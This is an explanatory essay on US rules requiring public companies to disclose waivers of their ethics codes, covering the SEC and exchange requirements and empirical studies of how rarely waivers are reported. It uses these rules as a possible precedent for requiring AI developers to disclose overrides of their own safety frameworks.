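# Disclosed waivers of corporate ethics codes as a precedent for AI safety overrides

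## What is an ethics-code waiver, and what would its counterpart be in AI safety?

An ethics-code waiver is a company's decision to excuse one of its officers from a provision of its code of ethics, the written standards of conduct for the people who run it. Since 2003, US public companies have had to promptly disclose any waiver they grant to their chief executive, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer or controller. The requirement followed the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company whose board had let its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, run partnerships that traded with Enron itself. Mori's *A Proposal to Revise the SEC Instructions for Reporting Waivers* traces the law to the attention the collapse drew to how Enron applied its code to such deals. Congress imposed the requirement in section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission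 (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, set out the details in January 2003.

Companies that develop advanced AI also write rules for themselves. Their safety frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they then require. If a developer goes ahead with a model without meeting one of these requirements, that is an override, the closest equivalent in AI safety to an ethics-code waiver.

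### Boards, conflicts and codes

Shareholders own a large corporation but don't run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and the other officers, sets their pay, supervises them and decides the largest matters itself. Many directors are outsiders with jobs elsewhere, who meet several times a year and depend on the officers for most of what they know about the business. State law generally puts directors under a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for the benefit of others, here the shareholders. In the release that adopted the waiver rule, the SEC (2003) said that in practice this duty calls for directors to learn the relevant facts and look at information with a "critical eye" before acting on it.

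Officers also owe the company loyalty. Rodrigues (2009), in *From Loyalty to Conflict*, complains that corporate law has developed this duty mostly for directors and largely ignored the chief executives and finance chiefs who make the real decisions. She notes that businesspeople rarely talk about loyalty and instead talk about conflicts of interest. A person has a conflict of interest when her position obliges her to pursue one interest but a bias pulls her toward a contrary one. For example, a university official who recommends student lenders and owns shares in one of them has a conflict, because recommending that lender may make her shares more valuable. Rodrigues takes this example from a 2007 student-loan scandal.

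A person can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. In Rodrigues's example, a founder lends her company money at below the market rate to get it through a credit crunch. The company may well benefit. But the founder is on both sides of the deal, so her judgment of its terms is suspect, and she may not notice the problem because her motives are good. The company therefore needs someone without a stake in the loan to review it. Lawyers call her loan a related-party transaction, which is a deal between a company and one of its insiders, or a person or business close to an insider.

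A code of ethics is a company's written rules for how its people must behave. Conflicts of interest are the most common subject, though most codes also require obedience to the law, and many add aspirations about the environment or the local community. Companies include conflict provisions because an officer who steers business to himself takes money from the shareholders. They also have other motives for adopting a code. It brings problems among employees to the board's notice, and it can give the board grounds to dismiss a senior executive without an expensive severance payment. An effective ethics program can also reduce the fine if a court convicts the corporation of a crime.

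Codes are also meant to teach. Rodrigues cites research on corporate whistleblowing hotlines, where many callers want advice on how to behave and have no wrongdoing to report. The finance chief of the Walt Disney Company once claimed not to have known that putting one's own interests ahead of the shareholders' breached the duty of loyalty. Rodrigues therefore proposes education as the remedy. Ignorance does not explain Enron very well, though, since Fastow told the board about his conflict of interest and the board let him proceed.

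### Why the usual US remedy is disclosure

For conflicts of interest like Fastow's, Congress required companies only to say whether they had a code of ethics for their senior financial officers, to explain why if they had none, and to report changes and waivers. It could have forbidden senior officers to do business with their own companies. *Placebo Statutes?* (Langevoort 2010) points out that the same Act bans such conflicts outright when they involve loans.

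Federal law regulates so lightly partly because it divides the work with the states. State corporate law decides whether a deal with an insider is fair, normally by asking whether disinterested people approved it with full knowledge. Langevoort sees no sign that Congress wanted to displace that. Federal securities law deals mainly in information. The Supreme Court wrote in 1963 that the securities statutes shared the purpose of replacing "buyer beware" with full disclosure, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act belongs to the same tradition. The SEC relied on that tradition when commenters asked for a list of ethical principles that every code must contain. It declined because it thought that codes should vary from company to company and that this variation suited a "disclosure-based regulatory scheme."

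The theory behind such a scheme is that publicity can partly substitute for a prohibition. A shareholder who learns that the board has excused the finance chief from the conflict-of-interest rules can sell, vote against the directors, question the board or sue. An officer who expects the market to hear of a waiver may decide not to ask for one. This assumes that the company reports the waiver, and Langevoort doubts that disclosure rules ever bring the worst cases to light, since insiders who hide a crooked deal will not announce it in a filing. On his account, the rules are useful afterwards, because failing to disclose is itself a federal violation, which gives shareholders a remedy where state law often offers too little. That is a more modest aim than transparency, and it depends on someone enforcing the rule.

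### Waiver, approval, amendment and silence

A written rule can remain unchanged but not apply in a particular case. Suppose a landlord does not want dogs in the building.

- Waiver: the lease forbids pets, and the landlord tells one tenant that she may keep her terrier all the same.
- Approval: the lease forbids pets unless the landlord consents, the tenant asks, and the landlord consents.
- Amendment: the landlord strikes the pet clause from every lease in the building.
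- Silence: the landlord hears barking all winter and does nothing.

In every case there is a dog in the building, but the neighbors would learn different things from reading their leases, and only in some cases has anyone departed from what the lease says.

In corporate law, a waiver is the company's approval of a material departure from a provision of its code. The provision stays in force for everybody else, so a shareholder who reads the code will misunderstand what the company allows unless somebody tells her about the exception. Section 406 was meant to prevent that misunderstanding.

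It is less clear whether approval under the code counts as a waiver. In the typical arrangement Langevoort describes, an officer reports a conflict and disinterested directors decide whether the deal is fair to the company. Many lawyers say that if the directors find it fair, the officer has complied with the code and the company has no waiver to report. Langevoort thinks the word is ambiguous. Enron's insiders called the board's decision about Fastow a waiver, even though Enron's code expressly gave the board the power to approve such arrangements. On the lawyers' narrow reading, the episode that produced the waiver rule would not have involved a waiver.

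An amendment changes the code for everyone it covers, from then on. It keeps the written rules consistent with conduct, so it is more honest than a quiet exception, but it can serve the same end. If a company drops a prohibition before its finance chief would violate it, he never needs a waiver. The SEC's rule also covers amendments that affect the required parts of the code and apply to the covered officers. Rodrigues suspects that the duty to report waivers has pushed companies toward weaker codes.

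The last of the four is silence after a breach. The SEC calls it an implicit waiver when an executive officer knows of a material departure and the company fails to act within a reasonable time. Without this provision, a company could avoid disclosure by ignoring the breach, which would be easier than granting a formal exception. Silence is also the hardest of the four for an outsider to detect, because there is no decision to find.

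### Safety frameworks and overrides

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then requires. Developers write their own frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The research organization METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Most of the policies set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must protect it against theft and misuse to a stated standard. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. An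 override is a decision to go ahead with development or deployment even though such a requirement has not been met.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that Astra, the company's newest flagship model, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. No earlier OpenAI model had received that designation. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of strongly defended targets without step-by-step human direction. The designation obliges OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards, even during development, and continuing without them would have been an override. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for research, internal use and release to customers, and a developer could override a requirement at any of these stages.

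Safeguards take resources to run, which tempts companies to override them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

An AI developer could get out of a rule in any of the four ways. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. If this rule were part of a safety framework, letting one urgent project start on day five would be an override. If the framework allowed the chief executive to shorten the wait and he did so, the company would be following its own procedure. Cutting the wait to seven days for all models would be an amendment.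 The fourth way would be for managers to learn that a team had started on day three and take no action. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic has done any of this, and Amodei said that the company may lengthen the wait.

Amendment is the route with the fullest public record. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. Some of the changes tighten the rules. According to Anthropic's dated change notes, the April 29 version gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the company's management, the power to approve the choice of external reviewers. Other developers are rewriting their policies too. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework as Astra neared the critical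 threshold, and two weeks later OpenAI placed Astra at that threshold. Rewriting a policy at such a moment may be sensible, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the rule was improved or changed for the developer's convenience.

Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a developer is following the current version of its framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organizations now use, but finds that they vary substantially in enforceability. Outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardized external audits exist. Anthropic (2026) called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it released the third version in February. By then "voluntary" was no longer fully accurate, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires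 large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Anthropic now has both a code of ethics and a safety framework under public scrutiny. The code came under the SEC's rules when the company listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. If the board excuses the finance chief from the code, section 406 requires the company to report it. Section 406 does not cover overrides of the safety framework, although they could matter to many people who own no shares.

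If a developer had to disclose each override of its own safety rules, it might override them less often, or it might override them just as often but leave the public better informed. The ethics-waiver rule is a precedent for such a duty, and its record over more than twenty years is poor. Rodrigues and Stegemoller, in *Placebo Ethics*, found one disclosed waiver in five years among 200 randomly selected companies. Even Langevoort, who defends the regulators against much of the criticism, agrees that the rule has produced little of value.

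## What must a US public company disclose when it waives its code?

A US public company that must disclose a waiver of its code of ethics has four business days to publish the nature of the waiver, the officer's name and the date. It can do so on its website or on Form 8-K, a short report that public companies use to announce important events. Congress outlined this duty, the SEC supplied most of the details, and the stock exchanges extended the duty to more people.

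### What Congress ordered

Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers only codes of ethics for senior financial officers, meaning the chief financial officer and the controller or chief accounting officer. It told the SEC to require "immediate disclosure" of any change to such a code or waiver of it, on Form 8-K or over the internet. The section defines a code of ethics by what the code should promote, such as honest conduct and the ethical handling of conflicts of interest, but it does not define a waiver.

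The official record gives only limited support to Mori's view that the section traces to Enron. The Senate Banking Committee, which drafted the Senate's version of the Act, held ten hearings in early 2002 on the problems that Enron and other companies had exposed. But in its report on the bill, the committee discussed codes of ethics only briefly. It reasoned that investors have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a company holds its financial officers to ethical standards, which is a better reason to disclose a code than to disclose waivers. The floor debate in July 2002 was mostly about auditors, the new board that would oversee them, and criminal penalties.

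The SEC was no more explicit about Enron. Its proposed rules that October (SEC, 2002) began with "recent events involving allegations of misdeeds" by executives, auditors and others. The proposal's background section names Enron only in a footnote, in the headline of a *USA Today* article. In its January 2003 adopting release, the SEC explained the waiver requirement without mentioning Enron in the body of the discussion.

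The better evidence for the link is how closely Section 406 matches the Enron case. Enron's board had exempted its finance chief from the conflict-of-interest provisions of the company's code. Section 406 applies to finance chiefs but not chief executives, puts conflicts of interest first in its definition of a code of ethics, and requires companies to disclose waivers. It is hard to see why Congress would have thought of waivers without Enron. This is still an inference, and it does not show what Congress expected disclosure to achieve.

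### What the SEC added and dropped

Congress gave the SEC 180 days to issue final rules. The SEC combined the section with two others, on internal controls and on financial experts in audit committees, in one rulemaking and received over 200 comment letters. The definition of a financial expert drew the most comment.

The SEC's largest addition was the chief executive. The SEC reasoned that a company would hold its chief executive to at least the same standards as the financial officers who report to him, and some investors wrote that they wanted to know whether companies did. A few commenters also wanted to include directors, all executive officers and ordinary employees, but the SEC did not adopt that suggestion.

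The SEC also broadened the definition of a code of ethics. Congress had listed three things a code should promote, and the SEC proposed three more and adopted two of them.

| What the code must promote | Section 406 | SEC proposal, October 2002 | Final rule, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and ethical conduct, including the ethical handling of conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoidance of conflicts of interest, including disclosure of deals and relationships that could cause one | No | Yes | No |
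| Full, fair, accurate, timely and understandable disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance with laws and regulations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt internal reporting of violations of the code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability for following the code | No | Yes | Yes |

The SEC dropped the element closest to what had happened at Enron. The proposal would have required a code to promote avoiding conflicts of interest and disclosing, to a person named in the code, any material transaction or relationship that could reasonably be expected to lead to one. The SEC removed this element because it thought the requirement of honest conduct and ethical handling of conflicts already covered it.

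Handling a conflict ethically does not always mean avoiding it. An officer can handle a conflict ethically by telling the board about it and staying out of the negotiations, but he avoids it only if the company does not do the deal. Under the final rule, a company can adopt a code that permits conflicts as long as somebody approves them, and lawyers disagree about whether such an approval is a waiver. The remaining requirement on internal reporting covers only violations of the code, and an officer whose relative is about to bid for a contract may not have violated anything yet.

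The SEC encouraged companies to write broader codes than the rule required. It had proposed that each company file its code with its annual report, but companies objected that some codes were very long and included much detail of no interest to investors. The final rule therefore lets a company file the code, post it on its website or promise a free copy to anyone who asks. This choice affects how useful a disclosed waiver will be, because a reader needs the code to understand the waiver.

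### How the rule works

Item 406 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the parts of company filings outside the financial statements, defines a code of ethics and requires a company to disclose whether it has one. Item 5.05 of Form 8-K requires the company to report amendments and waivers.

Companies that file regular reports with the SEC must disclose waivers. Issuers of asset-backed securities are exempt because they are typically passive pools of loans or other assets, without a board or officers. Companies that qualify as "foreign private issuers" may wait until their next annual report, so shareholders may not learn for more than a year about a waiver granted to the finance chief in the first week of the financial year. The SEC allowed this delay because it had no other rules requiring foreign companies to report events as they happened, but it encouraged them to disclose waivers sooner.

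A company that explains in its annual report why it has no code has no waivers to disclose. The SEC gave companies time to prepare because it thought a company without a suitable code "may be harmed by having to disclose these facts" even if it meant to adopt one. The requirement first applied to annual reports for financial years ending on or after July 15, 2003, and each company's duty to disclose waivers began when it filed its first such report.

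A company with a code must disclose a waiver only if it meets two conditions. The waiver must apply to the chief executive, finance chief, chief accounting officer or controller, or someone who performs a similar function, and the waived provision must relate to one of the five elements in the final definition. Many codes also cover other matters. For example, if a code requires officers to fly economy class, the company can probably let its chief executive fly business class without disclosing it. The SEC limited the duty so that companies would not shorten their codes to reduce what they had to disclose.

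The company must also have waived the provision, either expressly or implicitly, by failing to act within a reasonable time on a departure that an executive officer knows about. An executive officer is the president, a vice president who runs a major unit or function, or anyone else who makes policy for the company. The SEC defined both kinds of waiver after commenters on its proposal asked for guidance, but it did not specify how long a reasonable time is or what counts as action. A company therefore has some room to avoid reporting an implicit waiver by arguing that it was still looking into the matter, or that speaking privately to the officer involved was enough.

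For a waiver that meets these conditions, Item 5.05 requires a brief description of its nature, the name of the officer and the date. For an amendment, it requires the date and nature of the change, but companies may leave out technical or administrative changes. The SEC's rule does not require a company to give its reasons for a waiver, say who approved it or state the value of the deal that made it necessary.

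The deadline was originally five business days. In 2004 the SEC reorganized Form 8-K, gave the requirement its present number and shortened the deadline to four business days, which is still the rule in December 2026.

A company can post the information on its website instead of filing the form, within the same four days, if its latest annual report gave the website's address and said the company would use this method. Some commenters told the SEC that a website would not reach enough people, but the SEC kept the option because Congress had clearly intended companies to have it. The notice must stay on the website for at least 12 months, after which the company can take it down but must keep a copy for at least five years. Once it is taken down, an outsider will not find it in the SEC's database of filings either.

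In estimating the paperwork, the SEC assumed that each company would file a Form 8-K about a change to its code or a waiver once every three years, and that each report would take five hours to prepare. At that rate, the companies that Rodrigues and Stegemoller sampled would have filed about 330 reports in five years, but only one waiver turned up. The comparison is loose because the SEC counted changes and waivers together and didn't explain where its figure came from.

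### What the stock exchanges require

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq have their own rules, which the SEC approved in November 2003. These apply only to companies listed on the exchange, but they are stricter than the SEC's rule in some respects. A listed company must have a code and cannot simply explain why it has none. The code must cover all directors, officers and employees, and the company must disclose any waiver it grants to a director or executive officer. The exchange's rule therefore covers a waiver for the head of sales or a member of the audit committee, which the SEC's rule does not.

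The exchanges also control who can grant a waiver. Under the NYSE's rules, only the board or one of its committees may waive the code for a director or executive officer, so a chief executive cannot excuse the finance chief. Nasdaq required approval by the full board until 2023, when it changed its rule to accept approval by a board committee as well. This makes a waiver somewhat easier to obtain.

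The NYSE and Nasdaq both require companies to disclose a waiver within four business days. Nasdaq's guidance also requires the company to give its reasons, which the SEC and the NYSE do not, although one sentence may be enough.

The NYSE restored much of what the SEC had cut from its definition of a code. In its commentary on the rule, the NYSE advises listed companies to have a policy that prohibits conflicts of interest and to give their people a way to report potential conflicts. It also explains the purpose of disclosure more clearly than Congress or the SEC did. The NYSE expected disclosure to discourage casual and questionable waivers, and to let shareholders judge how well the board had used its power to grant them.

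The exchanges' rules are weaker than the SEC's when a company fails to act on a breach. The NYSE's four-day deadline starts when the board or a committee decides to grant a waiver. If the directors never hear of a breach, or hear of it and do nothing, the deadline never starts. In those cases investors depend on the SEC's definition of an implicit waiver, which covers only the small group of officers named in its rule.

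### An example: the finance chief's sister

Suppose a Nasdaq company's code forbids it to buy from any business owned by an officer's close relative. The finance chief's sister owns a trucking firm that makes the lowest bid for a delivery contract worth $2 million a year.

The finance chief tells the board about her sister, and on a Monday the directors vote to accept the bid anyway. The ban remains in the code, so the board has approved a material departure from it. By Friday the company must file a Form 8-K, or post a notice on its website if it has announced that it will disclose waivers there. Under the original deadline it would have had until the following Monday. It must name the finance chief, give the date of the vote and describe what the board waived. Because it is listed on Nasdaq, it must also give a reason, and the low price would be enough. It can leave out the size of the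 contract and the name of the trucking firm.

The outcome is less clear if the finance chief signs the contract without telling anyone, and in April the general counsel, who is an executive officer, notices the sister's name on an invoice and does nothing. Once a reasonable time has passed, the company has granted an implicit waiver and must disclose it as if the board had voted for it. The company is supposed to report the date of the waiver, but no specific event marks when it was granted. The general counsel would also probably prepare the filing, in which he would have to report his own failure to act.

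If he goes to the directors instead, and they cancel the contract and cut the finance chief's bonus, the company has acted and there is no implicit waiver. Item 5.05 then doesn't require the company to tell shareholders that the finance chief broke the code, because the rule covers only breaches that a company tolerates. There is also no implicit waiver if the only person who notices the invoice is a clerk who keeps it to himself. The definition doesn't settle whether the finance chief's own knowledge counts, since she is an executive officer and knew of the breach from the start. It refers to a departure that "has been made known to" an executive officer, which suggests that someone else has to tell her or find out.

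The board could also amend the code. Suppose that a month before the sister bids, the directors replace the ban with a provision that lets the company buy from officers' relatives whenever it has obtained three competing offers. This is a substantive amendment to a conflict-of-interest provision that applies to the finance chief, so the company must report the date and nature of the change within four business days. The company does not have to mention the finance chief or her sister. When it later signs the contract, it complies with the amended code, so there is no waiver to disclose. Shareholders could learn from the notice that the company had relaxed its rule on relatives, but not that anyone was about to benefit.

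In all of these versions, if the contract goes ahead, shareholders should eventually learn of it from the proxy statement, the document that a company sends them before the annual meeting. The proxy statement must list deals of more than $120,000 in which an officer or a close relative has a material interest. It must also give each deal's approximate value, which the waiver rule does not require. But it may arrive many months after the company signed the contract. The waiver notice is useful because it arrives quickly and because shareholders learn from it that the company made an exception to its own rules.

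### Will the SEC's current review change the rule?

The $120,000 threshold may rise. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has proposed increasing it to better reflect what is material to investors, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. The SEC is also reviewing much of the rest of its disclosure regime. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), SEC Chair Paul Atkins invited the public to suggest changes to the regulation by April 13, 2026. He has complained that its requirements are "burying shareholders in an avalanche of immaterial information." Commenters could address any part of the regulation, including Item 406, except the provisions on executive pay, on which the SEC had already taken comments (Jones Day, *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul*, 2026).

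So far the SEC has not proposed to change the waiver rule as part of this review. Its proposal of November 13, 2026 deals with executive pay, and the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Item 406 among the provisions it would amend. The list does include Form 8-K, but the effects that Baker Botts' *Less Is More?* (2026) describes concern Item 5.02, under which companies report the departure and pay of senior officers. National Law Review's *Securities and Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026) also mentions Item 5.02 and not Item 5.05.

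A later proposal is more likely to matter. According to Baker Botts, the SEC is working on changes to the business, risk and governance requirements of Regulation S-K, and a disclosure rule about codes of ethics would fit under governance. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what appears to be a line-by-line review of the regulation and reports that Atkins wants to leave governance standards to the states.

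The SEC has less freedom here than with rules it invented, because Congress ordered it to require disclosure of codes, changes and waivers. It could more easily remove what it added in 2003: coverage of the chief executive, the elements on internal reporting and accountability, and the definition of an implicit waiver. Without that definition, the general counsel in the example could ignore the invoice and the company would probably have nothing to report. Even when Congress orders a rule, its details are not protected. The November proposal would sharply reduce pay disclosures that Congress required in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A&O Shearman expects final rules on some of the SEC's existing proposals in early 2027, but doubts that all the reforms will survive a change of administration.

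## How often are waivers disclosed, and how many go undisclosed?

Companies almost never disclose waivers. Rodrigues and Stegemoller's 2010 article, still the best evidence on the subject, reports that all US public companies filed a total of 36 with the SEC in the six years after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In their random sample of 200 companies, they found one disclosed waiver in five years. They also found 33 instances in which a company seemingly should have notified the public but did not. They inferred this last number from other documents, so it is less certain than the other two.

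### How to find a waiver that nobody reported

If a company discloses no waivers of its code, an outsider cannot tell whether it granted none or granted one without disclosing it. Rodrigues and Stegemoller addressed this by using proxy statements, where companies must list larger deals with insiders (the threshold is now $120,000) whatever their codes say.

Suppose a proxy statement shows that a company rents a warehouse from its chief executive, and the company's code forbids officers to do business with the company. If the board approved the lease, it granted a waiver. If the board did nothing, the company probably granted an implicit waiver, because at least one executive officer must have known about the lease by the time the company listed it in the proxy statement. Either way, the company should have published a notice within days, and if it didn't, it apparently violated the rule.

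Now suppose the code only tells officers to handle conflicts of interest responsibly. The same lease would not breach the code, so the company would not have to disclose it. Rodrigues and Stegemoller separately counted cases in which a company had weakened its code so much that it no longer forbade conflicts like those at Enron.

The method finds companies that disclosed the lease in one document but not in another, so it misses any company that hid it from both. Langevoort's doubt that disclosure rules ever expose the worst deals therefore applies to the cross-check as well, and a finance chief who conceals a deal from the board will not show up in these figures.

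### What the cross-check found

Rodrigues and Stegemoller circulated a working paper in 2009 and published the article the following year. Some of the figures changed in between.

| | Working paper, 2009 | Published article, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the random sample | 200 | 200 |
| Years covered by the sample | 4 | 5 |
| Waivers disclosed in the sample | 1 | 1 |
| Instances of apparent violation | 30 | 33 |
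| Instances in which the code was too loose to breach | 74 | 70 |
| Waivers filed with the SEC by all public companies | 36 | 36 |
| Years covered by that count, from the Act's passage | 4 | 6 |

The changes are small, but the number of loose codes fell even though the period grew by a year. Some cases must have been dropped or reclassified, which suggests that deciding whether a company had broken its code or had a loose one was partly a matter of judgment.

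The total of 36 is odder. The two descriptions can't both be exact, because then no company would have filed a waiver in the two extra years, and an earlier survey by Rodrigues found four in the first half of 2007 alone. More likely, both descriptions cover the same filings but measure the period differently, since no company had to report a waiver until the second half of 2003 at the earliest. If so, companies filed about seven a year.

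The table counts instances, and one company could account for several of them. In *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers Under SOX* (2010), a Truth on the Market blog post about the working paper, the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne treated each instance as a separate company. He concluded that 15% of the sample was apparently violating the law and 37% had evaded it through loose codes, which may overstate both shares. The published figures show only that at most 33 of the 200 companies (16.5%) apparently broke the rule and at most 70 (35%) avoided breaking it because their codes were loose.

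More than 70 companies in the sample had loose codes. Manne quotes Rodrigues and Stegemoller as reporting that most of the 200 companies did not forbid related-party transactions, which means at least 101 did not. The 70 are presumably the cases in which the code was loose and the proxy statement also showed a deal that a stricter code would have caught.

One disclosed waiver against 33 apparent violations implies a disclosure rate of roughly 3%, though the two figures aren't quite comparable because the waiver may have concerned something a proxy statement would never show, such as the timing of a share sale. The ratio still gives a fair idea of how little the notices reveal about officers who do business with their own companies.

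A single event is also weak evidence of how often companies disclose waivers. Two hundred companies over five years make at most 1,000 company-years, so the estimated rate is one waiver per 1,000. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of one is about 0.03 to 5.6. Even at the top of that range, the average company would disclose a waiver about once in 180 years. The separate count of SEC filings also suggests a low rate, since one waiver per 1,000 company-years would mean six a year in a market of 6,000 companies.

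### How solid are the 33 and the 70?

Langevoort, who disagrees with some of the legal argument, calls the article extremely valuable for its empirical findings. He also points out that the SEC's staff regularly reviews company filings, so it could have spotted that notices were missing at least as easily as the two authors did.

The dispute is mostly about the 70. Rodrigues and Stegemoller suggest that a code which permits related-party transactions may itself break the law, because a ban is "reasonably necessary" to promote the ethical handling of conflicts. Manne considers this a stretch and knows of no court decision or SEC ruling that supports it. Langevoort thinks a code needs to prohibit only those conflicts that an officer hides or that are unfair to the company. Manne and Langevoort have the stronger argument, because the SEC left the avoidance of conflicts out of its final definition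 of a code, which makes it hard to argue that a code must ban them.

The phrase "watering down" also implies a change that the study did not measure. The 70 show what the codes allowed, and some of those codes may have been just as weak before 2002. Manne had predicted that companies would relax their codes to avoid reporting waivers. The finding suited his argument, but he concedes that it doesn't show that they did. Showing that would require comparing the same companies' codes before and after the Act.

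The 33 are better supported, but they are only apparent violations. Some may be violations only if a board's approval under the code counts as a waiver, which is disputed. If it doesn't count, 33 is the maximum number of violations among the deals that the cross-check could detect.

Some of the companies may also have disclosed the deal promptly on Form 8-K. Item 1.01 of the form requires companies to report material contracts outside the ordinary course of business, and Langevoort reads its instructions as putting contracts with insiders in that category. A shareholder who saw such a report would have learned about the deal, but not that the code prohibited it. Rodrigues and Stegemoller doubt that companies comply well with this requirement either. Langevoort notes that compliance is hard to test because the duty covers only material contracts and outsiders can't easily judge which ones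 are material.

### What the disclosed waivers were about

Rodrigues's earlier survey gives the best idea of what companies report. She read the Form 8-Ks about codes of ethics that companies filed in the first half of 2007. In 98 cases a company had amended its code or filed a new one, and in four it had granted a waiver. The 36 waivers in the later study presumably include these four.

Three of the four concerned blackout periods, the weeks when a company bars insiders from trading its shares because they may know more about its results than the public does.

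- American Capital Strategies let two officers set up a trading plan during a blackout. Under such a plan, shares are bought or sold on a fixed schedule that the officer can't control afterwards, which is meant to protect him from a charge of insider trading.
- National Coal permitted a sale of shares outside its normal trading window. The board explained that the sale was a single block to one institutional investor, that the company had published its annual results seven days earlier, and that its plan left five months between trading windows.
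- Open Solutions allowed its chairman and chief executive to give shares to charity during a blackout. The board had determined that he had no inside information, and the company said that he had chosen the date for tax reasons.

PriceSmart's waiver is the only one that resembles what happened at Enron, because the insiders were doing business with their own company. Managers had "from time to time" flown on a private plane partly owned by officers and shareholders. PriceSmart had also bought a one-sixteenth share in a corporate jet from a company its managers owned. According to the filing, PriceSmart paid the market price or less for the flights and got a better rate on the jet than NetJets, a large seller of shared aircraft, would have offered.

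Rodrigues calls all four "routine, innocuous, and mundane", and it is hard to disagree. In at least three of them, the company volunteered a justification that the SEC's rule does not require. A board has more reason to avoid filing a notice when it lacks a good explanation, so the disclosed waivers are a poor guide to the undisclosed ones. Rodrigues and Stegemoller similarly concluded from the full set of 36 that companies report innocuous matters as waivers and reveal more troubling ones, if at all, in less visible ways.

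### How the stock market reacted

Part of the evidence for that conclusion comes from event studies, which measure how a company's share price moves when news comes out. The textbook chapter *Event studies* traces the method's development through work from the late 1960s on stock splits and earnings announcements. Share prices move every day for many reasons, so the researcher first has to estimate how the price would have moved without the news.

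A common way is to look at how the share has usually moved with the whole market. The abnormal return is then

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

where a and b come from the share's past behavior. Suppose that a is zero and b is 1.2, which means that the share tends to move 20% more than the market. If the market rises 1% on the day of the filing, the expected return is 1.2%. If the share rises only 0.7%, the abnormal return is −0.5%. The researcher usually adds up the abnormal returns over a few days around the filing and averages the result over all the companies. If the average is far enough from zero that chance is an unlikely explanation, the market reacted.

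Rodrigues and Stegemoller found that the stock market generally did not react to the waivers. They infer that the waivers contained nothing investors cared about. The four waivers from 2007 fit that explanation well, since few investors would sell their shares because a chief executive had donated some of his own at a time when the ethics code did not allow it.

But 36 filings are very few for this test. If abnormal returns in the days around a filing typically vary by about 4 percentage points from company to company, a plausible figure for smaller firms, the standard error of the average is 4 divided by the square root of 36, or about 0.67 points. The average would then have to be more than 1.3 points from zero to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If waivers cut share prices by 1% on average, a study of 36 filings would detect the effect only about one time in three.

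A 1% fall would also be a large reaction. For a company worth $1 billion, it is a loss of $10 million, which a waiver for a $2 million contract could not justify unless investors also concluded something worse about the board. An event study of this size might detect a scandal on the scale of Enron, but it would probably miss the ordinary cost of a bad deal with an insider.

If some waivers reassured investors and others alarmed them, the rises and falls would also cancel out in an average. The absence of a price reaction doesn't show that a waiver did the company no harm. Another textbook chapter, also called *Event Studies*, treats the market's reaction and the value a decision creates as separate questions. It cites 2026 research on corporate acquisitions, in which the price reaction to the announcement was unrelated to later measures of whether the deal had created value.

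So the null result is weak evidence about the disclosed waivers and no evidence about the undisclosed ones, which investors could not react to. The contents of the filings are better evidence that the disclosed waivers were trivial.

### What the counts miss

The most serious gap in the count of 36 filings is that companies can disclose waivers on their websites instead of on Form 8-K. Compliance Week, a trade publication for compliance officers, reported in an undated article that waivers were relatively rare and that companies had generally disclosed them on their websites. If that is right, companies disclosed more than 72 waivers in those years, over twice the number of filings. Even three or four times 36 would be few for thousands of companies over five or six years, but 36 can't be treated as the number of waivers disclosed. Rodrigues made the same point about her 2007 survey, and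 noted that at least one publication had advised companies to post their codes online because it made them easier to amend.

In some of the 33 apparent violations, the company may have obeyed the rule by posting a notice on its website. A company can take the notice down after 12 months, so a researcher who looks several years later may not find it.

The count of undisclosed waivers is also too low because the cross-check misses any deal below the proxy threshold. For example, it would miss a chief executive hiring his nephew for $90,000 a year against a code that forbids it. A company can have several such arrangements, each too small to list.

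The method that uncovered the 33 also misses every breach that is not a deal with the company. An officer may accept expensive gifts from a supplier, trade shares during a blackout or take a second job with a competitor, and the proxy statement's list of related-party transactions would not normally include any of these. Three of the four waivers in the 2007 survey were of this kind, so the method would have missed the most common type of waiver that companies were disclosing at the time.

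The SEC's rule also requires no waiver notice for controlling shareholders, who own enough of a company to decide its votes, unless they are also covered officers. This is true however strict the company's code is. Langevoort considers deals with controlling shareholders probably the most problematic kind of conflict, but no count of undisclosed waivers includes these deals.

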